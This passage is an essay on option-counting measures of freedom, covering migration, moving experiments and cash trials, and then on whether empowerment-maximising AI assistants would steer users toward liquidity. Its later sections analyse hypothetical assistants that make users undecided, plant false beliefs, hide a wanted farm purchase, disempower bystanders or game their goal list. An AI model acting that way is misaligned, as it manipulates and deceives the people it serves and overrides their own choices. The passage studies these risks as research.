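Here $\mu$ is larger when people respond more strongly to differences in pay. If 3% of people move each year and there are 49 other states, the bracket comes to 7.4. Each doubling of the number of destinations adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is one bit. Changing the period from a year to a month, with 0.25% of people moving each month, adds 2.5. So the estimated price of staying put depends on how the modeller divides places and time, much as an option count depends on how someone divides the world into options.

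Howard gives a deliberately silly example to show how large the effect can be. The average cost is at least 7.2 in these units if every house in the United States is its own region, but 1.3 if the only two regions are the even-numbered houses and the odd-numbered houses.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (2020; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2022), Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw put hypothetical choices to a nationally representative panel of American household heads in 2018 and 2019. Each choice was between staying put and moving to one of two other places. The places differed in household income and two other features, such as crime or distance from family, and were otherwise identical. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would pick each place, and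 most did this for sixteen choices. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much income people would give up for each desirable feature, or would need in return for doing without it.

They also asked people whether they were mobile (open to moving and able to), stuck (wanting to move but unable to) or rooted (strongly embedded in their community and not wanting to move). Ransom reports that 42% described themselves as mobile, 11% as stuck and 47% as rooted.

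On top of the money spent on the move itself, people would need an average of $54,000, about a year's income, to make up for moving. The figure was $23,000 (34% of income) for mobile people and $155,000 (230%) for rooted people, so a typical rooted person would need more than three times her present income to be as happy in an otherwise identical place. The median respondent would also give up over 43% of income to live near family (29% among the mobile and 56% among the rooted).

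If people can buy three goods in any quantity, losing 43% of income lowers their option count by 2.4 bits. Many people would accept that loss to live near their relatives, although relatives add nothing to a count of purchases. Moving to an otherwise identical town for 10% more pay adds 0.4 bits, so the move counts as a gain. Yet mobile people would want about 34% more pay before they agreed to move, and rooted people would want 230% more.

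Moving costs varied widely around the averages. About 20% of people had a moving cost of zero or less, so they would move for no extra pay, while nearly 25% had a cost above $100,000. These figures exclude the 12% of respondents who said in every scenario that they would certainly stay, whatever income the other places offered.

Koşar and colleagues found that respondents who later moved had given answers that implied much lower moving costs than those who stayed. This is some evidence that answers to hypothetical questions are related to what people do, though the two may not match. Rootedness was also distinct from poverty in the survey, since rooted and mobile people had similar incomes and levels of education. The stuck were less educated and in worse health, and according to Ransom, their average moving cost was under $27,000, close to that of the mobile.

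Ransom compares the traditional explanation, moving costs, with two others. People may not hear about jobs and homes elsewhere, or they may have lasting reasons to prefer where they are, such as a family or a job they like. Lasting preferences fit the data best. Because some people go back and others settle down, the share of people living in a different state from before grows with the square root of time, so 3% after one year would become about 9.5% after ten. If moving costs were the only explanation, the share would grow roughly in proportion to time and reach about 30%. Ransom cautions that nobody has yet tested a model that combines all three explanations.

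These explanations lead to different ways of helping people move. Tulsa, Oklahoma, pays remote workers $10,000 to move there, and also offers them a shared workspace, help finding a home and a ready-made group of peers. Ransom expects programmes that offer only money to do less well, though he notes that nobody has formally evaluated them. If he is right, a city that wants newcomers to stay has to offer the kind of ties that option counts record least well.

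### Who gains from leaving

People who say they would never leave might still be better off elsewhere. To find out, researchers need cases in which something other than people's own wishes decided who moved. One such case began in January 1973, when a volcano erupted on Iceland's Westman Islands, home to about 5,200 people. Everyone evacuated, and lava covered about a third of the houses in the town. Most of the other families could go home, while those whose houses were gone received compensation from a relief fund, which left them with money in place of a house.

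*The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) compared the two groups decades later. Families whose houses were destroyed were much more likely to move away for good. Since the lava's path had little to do with what the families were like, the researchers could estimate how moving affected the people who left because of the destruction. Moving raised children's annual earnings by roughly 83% and gave them 3.5 more years of schooling, according to the main results quoted in *溶岩流の岸辺のアルバム* (2021), a post on the Japanese economics blog himaginary. These estimates are very uncertain, according to the paper's published abstract.

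According to the working-paper abstract, people over 25 were slightly worse off, while those under 25 gained a great deal. Nakamura and colleagues found this surprising because the town was, and still is, relatively rich. Their explanation is that people differ in how well they suit the place where they are born. A fishing town may suit someone who is good at fishing, but a child who would make a good lawyer has to leave. If a parent and a child gained access to the same new towns, an option count could record the same increase for both, even though the child gained a great deal and the parent lost a little.

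The American Moving to Opportunity experiment found a similar pattern. Between 1994 and 1998, about 4,600 families in public housing in five cities entered a lottery. One group won a voucher to help with private rent, which at first they could use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. A second group won an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere, and a third won no voucher. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz followed up the children in 2016. Those who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and who moved with the restricted voucher, earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than they otherwise would have. Older children seem to have earned slightly less, though that result could be due to chance. The parents' earnings did not change, but earlier research had found that parents who moved were happier.

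The two vouchers come close to a test of whether more options are better. The ordinary voucher gave families a larger opportunity set, since they could use it in any neighbourhood, including all those open to families with the restricted voucher. But the estimated gain for young children was about half as large as with the restricted voucher. The difference may be due to chance, and families with the restricted voucher also had counselling to help them find a home. Still, there is no sign here that the extra neighbourhoods helped the children, who seem to have benefited from growing up in a better neighbourhood.

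About half of the families offered the restricted voucher never used it. A later experiment in Seattle suggests that many of them may have found it hard to move, rather than preferring to stay. Peter Bergman and colleagues gave some families with vouchers extra help with searching for a home and dealing with landlords. This raised the share who moved to areas where children tend to do well from 15% to 53%. Without the help, many of these families would have stayed in poorer areas even though they had a voucher they could use elsewhere.

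Eric Chyn found a similar result in 2018 for children in Chicago whose families had to leave public housing that the city demolished. As adults, they earned about 16% more than children from nearby buildings that stayed up. All of these studies concern particular kinds of places and mostly measure earnings. Higher income automatically raises a person's option count, so we can't use it to test whether the count tracks anything else she cares about.

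Frequent moves seem to be worse than a single move to a better place. Shigehiro Oishi and Ulrich Schimmack (2010) asked over 7,000 American adults how many times they had moved as children. Introverts who had moved more often were less satisfied with their lives, partly because they had fewer close relationships, and were more likely to die during the ten-year follow-up. Extraverts showed no such pattern. In 2024 Clive Sabel and colleagues also linked childhood moves to worse outcomes, using the records of over a million Danes. People who had moved once between the ages of 10 and 15 were about 41% more likely to be diagnosed with depression as adults than those who hadn't moved.

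Neither study shows that moving itself caused the harm. Families often move because of a divorce or a lost job, which could harm children even if they stayed in the same house. The lava and the housing lotteries are less open to this problem, so they are better evidence of cause and effect, but they can't show how moving five times affects a child.

### A thousand dollars a month

The research organisation OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and it gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income had been just under $30,000 a year, so the larger payments raised it by about 40%. In an option-counting measure with three goods, that increase adds about 1.5 bits.

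The first results, published in 2024, showed that recipients spent about $300 a month more than the comparison group, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. They saved more but also borrowed more, so their net worth hardly changed. Over the three years, they used the money much as Marta would use her coins once she knew that she wanted bread, whereas we might expect people who valued money mainly for its options to save much of it. But a full option count wouldn't necessarily have fallen, because someone who borrows to buy a car may gain in mobility what she loses in liquidity.

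The cash made people more likely to move house and to change neighbourhoods, which supports the idea that money buys mobility, at least for people who were short of money. But recipients spent most of the extra money on other things, and many stayed where they were.

Elizabeth Rhodes, Eva Vivalt and colleagues estimated that recipients also worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the other group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure. A measure based on what people can buy would include the lost wages but not the extra leisure, though under one that included different ways of spending time, the change might count as an improvement.

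Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but that these effects had faded by the second. The payments continued for another two years, so they still added as much to an option count as before. This isn't decisive evidence against the count, because Sen warned that people adapt to their circumstances, and someone who has got used to having enough food still benefits from it.

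Larger sums may have longer-lasting effects. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't won them, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Other research found that Swedish winners, too, chose to work somewhat less.

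## Would an empowerment-maximising assistant steer people toward liquidity?

The people in the cash trials decided for themselves how to use the money. An assistant designed to maximise its user's empowerment or goal-attainment power could influence such decisions through what it offers, recommends or delays. Researchers have built several such assistants, but have tested them on much simpler problems than managing someone's savings.

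### What researchers have built

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first empowerment-maximising assistant to help real users. They began with a gridworld, a simulated floor made of squares, where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person trying to reach one particular square. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square was the goal. Some versions guessed the goal from the person's movements. Another sampled 1,000 possible futures and tried to raise the logarithm of the number of different end states.

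| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two squares, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two squares, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing versions failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment version, which counted options, never got stuck, so it was safer when the assistant might be wrong about the goal. But it took nearly twice as long as the version with a short, correct list of possible goals.

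Real users then played a spacecraft-landing game. Computing empowerment took too long for the game, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the end states as a rough substitute. The assistant learned to keep the craft steady, and players succeeded more often.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced empowerment with effective empowerment to make the method work in larger environments. Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect later states given how she actually behaves, rather than how she could. Their assistant outperformed earlier methods in harder versions of the block world and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also prove that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that her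 possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that she could eventually reach any state. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone who loves one particular farm, which may never come up for sale again.

Heitzig and Potham tested an early version of goal-attainment power in a gridworld with a locked door. The person wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way.

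The gridworld tests mostly reward mobility, and the person gives up nothing to get it. She doesn't lose a job or a friend when a door opens, so these experiments can't show what an assistant would do if gaining mobility meant losing one.

An assistant that expands its user's options may reduce other people's, however. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the gridworld and trained the assistant to raise only the user's effective empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if his effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27–96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always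 do more harm. The same problem could arise in a property market. If an assistant put refundable deposits on three farms to keep Marta's options open, her neighbours couldn't buy any of them in the meantime.

In the most practical test so far, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained language models to suggest code and stop when the programmer reached a real decision. They cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that predictable text carries little information about what the programmer wants, so writing it herself gives her little influence.

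This method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant when another language model played the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The new assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted 8.1% of them, against 6.2% for the other model. The threshold was about 80% in the simulations but about 6% in the user study, so the designer partly chooses where a "decision" begins. All the problems were competition exercises, which differ from most programming work.

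None of these experiments involved money, housing or a move to another town. Companies publish few details of how they train commercial assistants, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them uses such an objective.

### Three ways to steer

An assistant could steer its user toward liquidity by giving her resources she can convert into other things, by advising her or setting defaults, or by changing what she wants. The four objectives reward these methods differently.

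Heitzig and Potham come closest to discussing money in a thought experiment about the first route. The world has features, such as whether a certain light is on, and a different person controls each one. That person flips a coin unless someone pays him one unit of money to choose. A goal specifies how some of the features should turn out. With ten features and $\zeta = 2$, a user with no money has 3.1 bits, because vague goals often come true by chance. Five units of money raise this to 9.4 bits, and ten raise it to 10.0. An assistant therefore has a strong reason to give her the first few units and almost none to give her the last few. In real life there are many more things to pay for, so the assistant's incentive to give her money would fade only once she had much more of it.

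Extra money raises effective empowerment only if the user would do something different with it. Suppose Marta can either stay in her village or leave, and either choice is certain to succeed. Her empowerment is 1 bit whatever she intends. If she is 95% likely to stay, her effective empowerment is only 0.29 bits. An assistant that raised her savings without making her any more likely to leave would gain nothing from this part of the score.

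An assistant can steer a person through the defaults it proposes, without giving her anything and while leaving all her options open. Suppose Marta has enough money either to buy a farm in her home village or to keep her choice of eight towns, and she accepts whatever her assistant proposes 70% of the time. If the assistant's model of the world includes only where she can live, she will have 3 bits of empowerment next year if she keeps the money and none if she buys the farm. Proposing that she keep the money therefore gives an expected score of 2.1 bits, while proposing the farm gives 0.9.

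Ellis and colleagues' method would set defaults differently. They suggest that future assistants could take actions the user would predictably have taken herself. If Marta has renewed her lease every January for ten years, such an assistant would probably renew it again. This steers her toward her habits instead of toward liquidity, which is good if she loves her home but bad if she has just never got round to leaving.

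The third route is the most worrying, and it raises effective empowerment most directly. If Marta's assistant made her so unsure about staying that she was equally likely to stay or leave, her score would rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit without any improvement in her situation. Myers and colleagues didn't find an assistant doing this, and the people in their simulations had no attachments to undermine. But an assistant that talks to its user every day has many opportunities to affect how settled she feels.

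Ordinary empowerment doesn't depend on what Marta wants now, but her wants affect which situations she will be in later. An assistant that looks ahead could therefore benefit if she lost interest in irreversible purchases. Goal-attainment power gives the assistant less reason to change her wants, because that measure doesn't depend on which of the listed goals she has.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can reward false beliefs, though. In one of their examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining her goal. If only one does, the cooperator has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so a robot can get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other won't. The robot's score is then higher than if both had known the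 truth. An assistant could similarly understate how much Marta's neighbours would help her on a farm, if this kept her from spending her savings. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between people's beliefs and its own model of how others behave.

| Objective | Giving convertible resources | Setting defaults | Changing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Du and colleagues) | Rewarded even if she would never use them | Favours keeping more states reachable | Rewarded if it stops her giving up later options |
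| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Rewarded if her actions would vary more | Favours situations in which she acts less predictably | Rewards making her undecided |
| Goal-attainment power (Heitzig and Potham) | Rewarded if they help with listed goals | Favours keeping more listed goals attainable | Can reward false beliefs |
| Completing predictable text (Ellis and colleagues) | Not rewarded | Favours what she would probably do anyway | Not rewarded, since the training text is fixed |

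### Asking before buying the farm

Suppose Marta tells her assistant to spend all her savings on the farm. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant to delay an irreversible order like this but eventually obey it, and they calculated how many times it would ask for confirmation first.

In their model, a person wants one of two things, and the robot commits in advance to obey once she has given the same order $k$ times in a row. Each time, she gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$. If her orders don't match, they start again. All $k$ orders are right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$, and all are wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$. Each step of waiting also reduces the value of success by her discount factor $\gamma$. Her capability for either goal is then:

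$$C = \frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right]}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 10% error rate, this gives 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it needs two and 0.958 if it needs three. The best choice is $k = 2$, so the robot asks for confirmation once, which cuts the chance that it eventually does the wrong thing from 10% to 1.2%. A second confirmation would cut it to 0.14%, but the gain is too small to justify the extra wait. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

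Marta would therefore get her farm after confirming the order once. But this calculation assumes that the robot cares only about her present power and not about her later power. The robot asks purely to catch mistakes. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham note that a robot that values her later power will ask more often, because the delay preserves it. (That paper also discounted waiting slightly differently, and the same numbers led the robot to ask twice.)

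Delay favours the savings over the farm, because only the farm can disappear. Suppose that at each step, including the first, there is a one in ten chance that another buyer takes the farm. If Marta wants the farm, asking for confirmation lowers her capability from 0.80 to 0.75. If she wants to keep her savings, asking raises it from 0.90 to 0.97, partly because she can't buy a lost farm by mistake. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum of the squared capabilities rises from 1.45 to 1.50. Because the assistant treats both goals alike, it asks, even though asking leaves Marta worse off if she wants the farm.

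The confirmation model also leaves out the possibility that the assistant never offers the farm. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot chooses whether to give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds to her options, but taking it removes nearly all of them. If she can otherwise attain 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is less than about one in a million.

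The same formula applies to buying a farm. Suppose Marta's savings let her attain eight goals, the chance to buy the farm adds a ninth, and buying it would leave her with two. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.99 would show her the farm only if the chance that she bought it at any step was below about one in 2,700. It would therefore hide the farm from people who wanted it and show it only to people who almost certainly didn't. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit is one in 27. If the description counted what she could do as a farmer and a neighbour, so that owning the farm let her attain at least eight goals, the assistant would always show it to her.

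### Cannell's case for optionality

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, defended empowerment as an objective in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He applied instrumental convergence to people's long-term values, arguing that an AI system needn't learn them all because most call for the same means. In his view, many human drives, including curiosity and the desire for status, come from a more general drive for empowerment. An assistant that keeps a person's long-run options open would, on this account, serve most of what she cares about, and she could make the remaining choices herself.

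Commenters objected that such an assistant might make its user hungrier for power, since a person who loves power will collect more of it. They also worried that it would never let her spend money. Cannell replied that the assistant should discount the future at a suitable rate, and that empowerment is a proxy only for long-term values. The assistant would have to learn her short-term values separately, which he thought much easier than learning all her values.

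Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem of money that nobody ever spends. It gives the assistant less reason to protect Marta's savings, but still no reason to want her to enjoy anything. Learned short-term values give it one, though someone then has to decide how much enjoyment is worth one bit of empowerment. In the shop with three goods, buying and burning a candle lowers Marta's empowerment by 0.38 bits if she has ten coins and 0.04 if she has a hundred. If an evening of candlelight counts for 0.1 bits, the assistant favours lighting the candle only when she has a hundred coins, so it would hold poorer people to a stricter standard for small pleasures.

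The replies are less effective against the worry about hunger for power. If the assistant taught Marta to enjoy watching her savings grow, it would both satisfy her short-term values and increase her options.

A larger difficulty is that many long-term values are specific. Marta's wish to farm in the village where she grew up may last for the rest of her life, and savings would satisfy it only if she eventually spent them on a farm there. Under Cannell's division, the assistant would learn that she likes candles in the evening but treat her plans for the next thirty years as a general need for options. He is probably right that a twenty-year-old can't know most of what she will want at fifty. But the few things she does know may matter more to her than all the others, and an assistant could learn those by asking.

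### When to expect steering

An assistant is most likely to steer its user toward liquidity when it looks many steps ahead, can affect which option the user takes, and works from a description that records purchases and addresses in more detail than local ties. The choice must also be hard to reverse. If Marta could sell the farm the next day for what she paid, buying it would leave her with almost as many options as before.

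An assistant that only finishes tasks for its user has little reason to steer her toward liquidity. The coding assistant learned from fixed text and got no reward for the programmer's later wealth. A forward-looking assistant may also favour the farm if its list of goals includes enough of what she could do there. And if she wants a farm but has no savings, she may need help building some up.

An experiment could tell these cases apart by varying something that affects the measure but makes no difference to the person. Suppose participants play a game in which they can hold cash or buy a farm, and the researchers pay some of them only for owning the farm at the end, so its resale value is of no use to them. The researchers could then vary the resale price from zero to the full purchase price, and give each player one of several assistants or none.

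If an empowerment-maximising assistant steers people toward liquidity, a low resale price should make players who want the farm buy it less often or later. An assistant that infers the player's goal should have little of this effect once it has worked out what she wants. Comparing the two would help separate steering from sensible caution about mistakes, since both assistants have reason to be more careful with a purchase that can't be undone. A further version could add roles in the village to the assistant's list of goals without changing the players' payments. If the effect shrank, the original effect would be at least partly due to how the world was described.

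Detecting a fall in purchases from 90% to 80% would take about 200 players in each group, far more than the 18 people in the coding study. Researchers could test for changes in what people want by letting players choose their own goals and asking them, before and after they use the assistant, how much they care about the farm. An hour-long game would probably not reveal the slower influence of an assistant that someone consults every day for years.

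## Can the measure be changed so that it stops favouring liquidity?

If researchers did find an assistant steering people toward liquidity, they could change what it maximises. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several amendments to option counting, mostly to answer Sen's objections or solve the problem of the red and blue cars. The eight-town model can show how each amendment changes the value given to savings and ties. Ada has savings and no ties, while Ben has ties in one town and can't afford to leave it. On a count of life paths, Ben needed 40 local roles to score higher than Ada.

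### Options a reasonable person might choose

One amendment ignores options that no reasonable person would choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, based their rules on the preference orderings that a reasonable person might have. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. On one reading, an option is essential if at least one reasonable ordering ranks it best in the set. To compare two sets, they pool the options, find the essential ones in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains.

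This answers Sen's objection to counting. If every reasonable person prefers each of three good options to each of three bad ones, none of the bad ones is essential when all six are pooled, so the good set ranks higher.

Money still raises the score, but more slowly. If every reasonable person wants more loaves, candles and notebooks, and has no use for leftover coins, only bundles that use up the whole budget can be anyone's favourite. There are 66 of these with ten coins and 231 with twenty, so doubling Marta's money adds 1.81 bits instead of 2.63. The score is also capped, because if the list contains fifty orderings without ties, no set can have more than fifty essential options, however rich its owner.

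For Ada and Ben, the result depends on who counts as reasonable. If no reasonable person would move more than once after choosing a first town, but every other path is some reasonable person's favourite, Ben overtakes Ada at 36 roles. If no reasonable person would ever move, he overtakes her at 17. If every possible ordering is reasonable, the rule becomes the plain count again and he needs 40. Puppe and Xu mention several ways to choose the orderings, such as using those of everyone in the person's society. Ben would do better if "society" meant his village than if it meant the whole country.

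The rule can also rank sets in a cycle. Suppose Marta could have a choice of three rented rooms, a choice of two city flats, or a cottage. Every reasonable person prefers the cottage to any of the rooms, but tastes otherwise differ. The rooms beat the flats by three essential options to two, the flats beat the cottage by two to one, and the cottage beats the rooms by one to zero. An assistant that always moved her to the better set would never stop moving her. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first also offers at least as much as the third. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if the essential options are always the ones that some single ordering ranks best.

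Scoring each set separately by the number of essential options it contains removes the cycle. But the three rooms then score higher than the cottage, even though nobody would choose any of them over the cottage, so Sen's objection applies again.

### Options that differ from one another

Another approach gives less credit to options that are alike. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) describes two versions. Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000 sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed in 2002 listing the attributes that matter, giving each a value, and adding up the values of the attributes that at least one option has.

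Counting attributes instead of bundles greatly reduces the effect of money. Suppose the list contains "at least one loaf", "at least two loaves" and so on, and likewise for candles and notebooks, all with equal value. Ten coins give Marta 30 attributes and twenty give her 60. Doubling her money multiplied the number of bundles by six, but it only doubles her score here, because combinations of goods no longer add anything extra.

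Bervoets and Gravel's rule compares sets by their two most dissimilar options. In their example of four ways to travel between two cities, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, so under this rule someone who can do both gains nothing from a bicycle or a car. They admit this is counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties with the next most dissimilar pair.

Grouping similar options can reverse the ranking of Ada and Ben. If it makes no difference which of the eight towns a person lives in, Ada has $2(2+r)^3$ distinct paths, where $r$ is the number of roles open to an established resident. Ben has $r^4$, so he needs only 6 roles to overtake her, and with 20 roles he leads by 2.9 bits. But someone could equally group the village's 20 roles into five kinds, since keeping the choir's accounts is much like keeping the church's. That puts Ada ahead again, with 686 paths to Ben's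 625. The ranking therefore depends on who does the grouping, since a city planner might find the villagers' roles alike and a villager might find all cities alike.

Measuring how much options differ is harder still. Bervoets and Gravel note that biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Similarly, few people could say how many times more a baker's life differs from a nurse's than from a pastry chef's.

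### Goals instead of influence

Goal-attainment power does not count influence over things that no listed goal depends on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who has three steps to act. She might want to enter any one of four rooms. There is also a board of seven switches that serves none of her goals. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond to her.

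| What responds | Distinguishable histories | Empowerment | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 |
| Doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | 4 |

At each of three steps, she can flip one of the seven switches or wait, which makes $8^3 = 512$ histories. With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or never enter one, which makes 13 histories. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore chooses the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it always does so in such environments when there are more switches than goals, and that its preference grows without limit as switches or steps are added. Her goal-attainment power is higher with the doors, which give her 2 bits.

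Much of what money adds to a plain count is like the switches. If Marta's only possible goals are to have bread, light or something to write on, one coin is enough to attain any one of them. More coins let her buy hundreds of other bundles without bringing any new goal within reach.

A finite goal family also caps the score. No capability can exceed 1, so $N$ goals give at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose Marta has eight possible goals, and the most expensive is a bakery that costs 40 coins. Ignoring discounting, she reaches the maximum of 3 bits with 40 coins, and a forty-first adds nothing. The list has to stay fixed, however, because adding "a bakery and a candle" as a ninth goal would give her a reason to want one more coin.

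The ceiling removes an assistant's reason to accumulate more than 40 coins, but the assistant still has a reason to avoid spending the first 40. If Marta buys the bakery and can no longer afford her other goals, her score falls from 3 bits to zero.

Mobility reaches a ceiling in the same way. If one of the goals is to swim, a second pool matters only if it can be reached more quickly or reliably than the first. If living in each of the eight towns counts as a separate goal, Ada has 3 bits and Ben has none. If the goals are instead to have work, a doctor, a choir and company, and every town offers all four, they both have 2 bits.

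Whoever writes the list of goals therefore decides most of the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal attainment could game the choice of its own goal family, and they don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham worry that the measure could be distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They consider avoiding the choice of goals by treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. This approach again leaves Ben needing 40 roles in the eight-town model without discounting.

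### Goals that take a lifetime

Goals can also describe a whole path instead of a single state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give "never enter the room" as an example. Staying in one town for thirty years is another.

Suppose the list has eleven goals. Eight are to live in a particular town at some point, one goal for each town. The other three are to be established in one town for at least one decade, at least two decades and at least three decades. The table counts the goals that Ada has attained or could still attain.

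| Decade for which Ada has just chosen a town | If she keeps moving | If she stays put |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 9 | 11 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 |

The score now reflects both what she gains by moving and what she loses by putting off settling down, whereas a count of towns left out the loss. At the end, the mover has lived in four towns, while the stayer has lived in one and attained all three goals of long residence, so they tie at 2 bits.

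Ben has 2 bits throughout, while Ada starts with 3.46. She can still choose thirty established years, so the goals that require them count as much for her as for him. Ben would start ahead only if the list had at least eight more goals that depend on ties he already has, such as being godfather to his school friends' children.

Discounting works against goals such as "never leave this town". In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version, the discount runs until success is certain, which for this goal is the end of the period. If each decade reduces a goal's value by a tenth and $\zeta = 2$, staying for four decades contributes at most 0.43 to the sum, while moving to another town in the next decade can contribute 0.81. To value long residence fairly, an assistant therefore needs either very little discounting or extra weight on slow goals.

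### A shorter menu

Because goal-attainment power allows for mistakes, a long menu can lower it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, Marta picks the one option out of $k$ that suits her goal with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, where $\beta$ is her degree of rationality. Adding up the $k$ possible goals gives:

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1}$$

The first term rises with $k$ and the second falls. They balance at the menu size given earlier, $k \approx (e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options and is worth 2.4 bits. A menu of all 286 bundles is worth only 0.3 bits.

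Ben does surprisingly well under this approach. If each life path is a goal, each decade brings a new menu, and $r = 20$, Ada has to choose from 34 combinations of town and role in most decades, while Ben chooses from 20. With the same $\beta$ and $\zeta$, he scores 9.60 bits and she scores 9.24. He leads when there are between 14 and about 64 roles. Beyond that, he falls behind again because his village offers more roles than he can cope with.

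An assistant can correct the measure's bias toward liquidity by showing Ada fewer options, without taking away her savings. If it shows her only the best 19 whenever she has more than 19, her score becomes almost the same as Ben's. Shorter menus make extra options worth less without making savings a burden, but they also let the assistant decide which towns she hears about.

People can often choose badly from the best menu. With 19 options, Marta picks the right one only 53% of the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 10 reduces the best menu to two options, and she then picks correctly 95% of the time. The size of the best menu depends just as much on the estimate of $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu also has about two options, so an assistant that rated someone's judgement as poor would offer that person very little choice.

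### Weighting goals by who wants them

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between ignoring people's goals and trying to serve them. The assistant would start out ignorant, form beliefs about the person's goals as it went along, and weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. If the weights $w_g$ add up to 1, the score can be written as:

$$I = \log_2\Big(N\sum_g w_g\,C_g^{\,\zeta}\Big)$$

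Equal weights give the original score.

Suppose each of the eight goals is to live in a different one of the eight towns, and there is no discounting. If Ben is 90% likely to want his own town, he scores 2.85 bits, and enough savings to live anywhere would add only 0.15. If he is 90% likely to want to leave, with the other seven towns equally likely, he scores −0.32 bits, and the same savings would add 3.32. Unlike a plain count, this score depends on whether Ben wants to stay or leave.

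Weights based on how many people hold each goal don't have this advantage. If only 1% of the population would choose Ben's town, he scores −3.64 bits even if he loves it. Savings would then add 6.64 bits, twice as much as they add for the Ben who wants to leave. Such weights penalise attachments to a particular place most, because few people share them.

Personal weights still leave some reason to hoard. Suppose Marta can buy the bakery in one step, but only by spending everything she has. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta = 2$, the weighted sum is 0.98 if she keeps the money, because every goal is then one step away. If she buys the bakery, the sum equals the probability that she wants to bake. The purchase therefore raises her score only if the assistant is more than 98% sure that she does.

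Weights based on people's preferences also give the assistant a reason to change those preferences. Making the unhappy Ben certain that he loved his town would add 3.32 bits, as much as giving him the savings to leave. A designer could reduce the danger by fixing the weights before the assistant starts work, but the weights would then stay the same even when Ben really changed his mind.

### A floor instead of a maximum

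The assistant could also protect people's power while pursuing another aim. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it might help its current user with whatever she wants, provided that people's power doesn't fall in the long run. They warn that some constraints of this kind may be impossible to satisfy.

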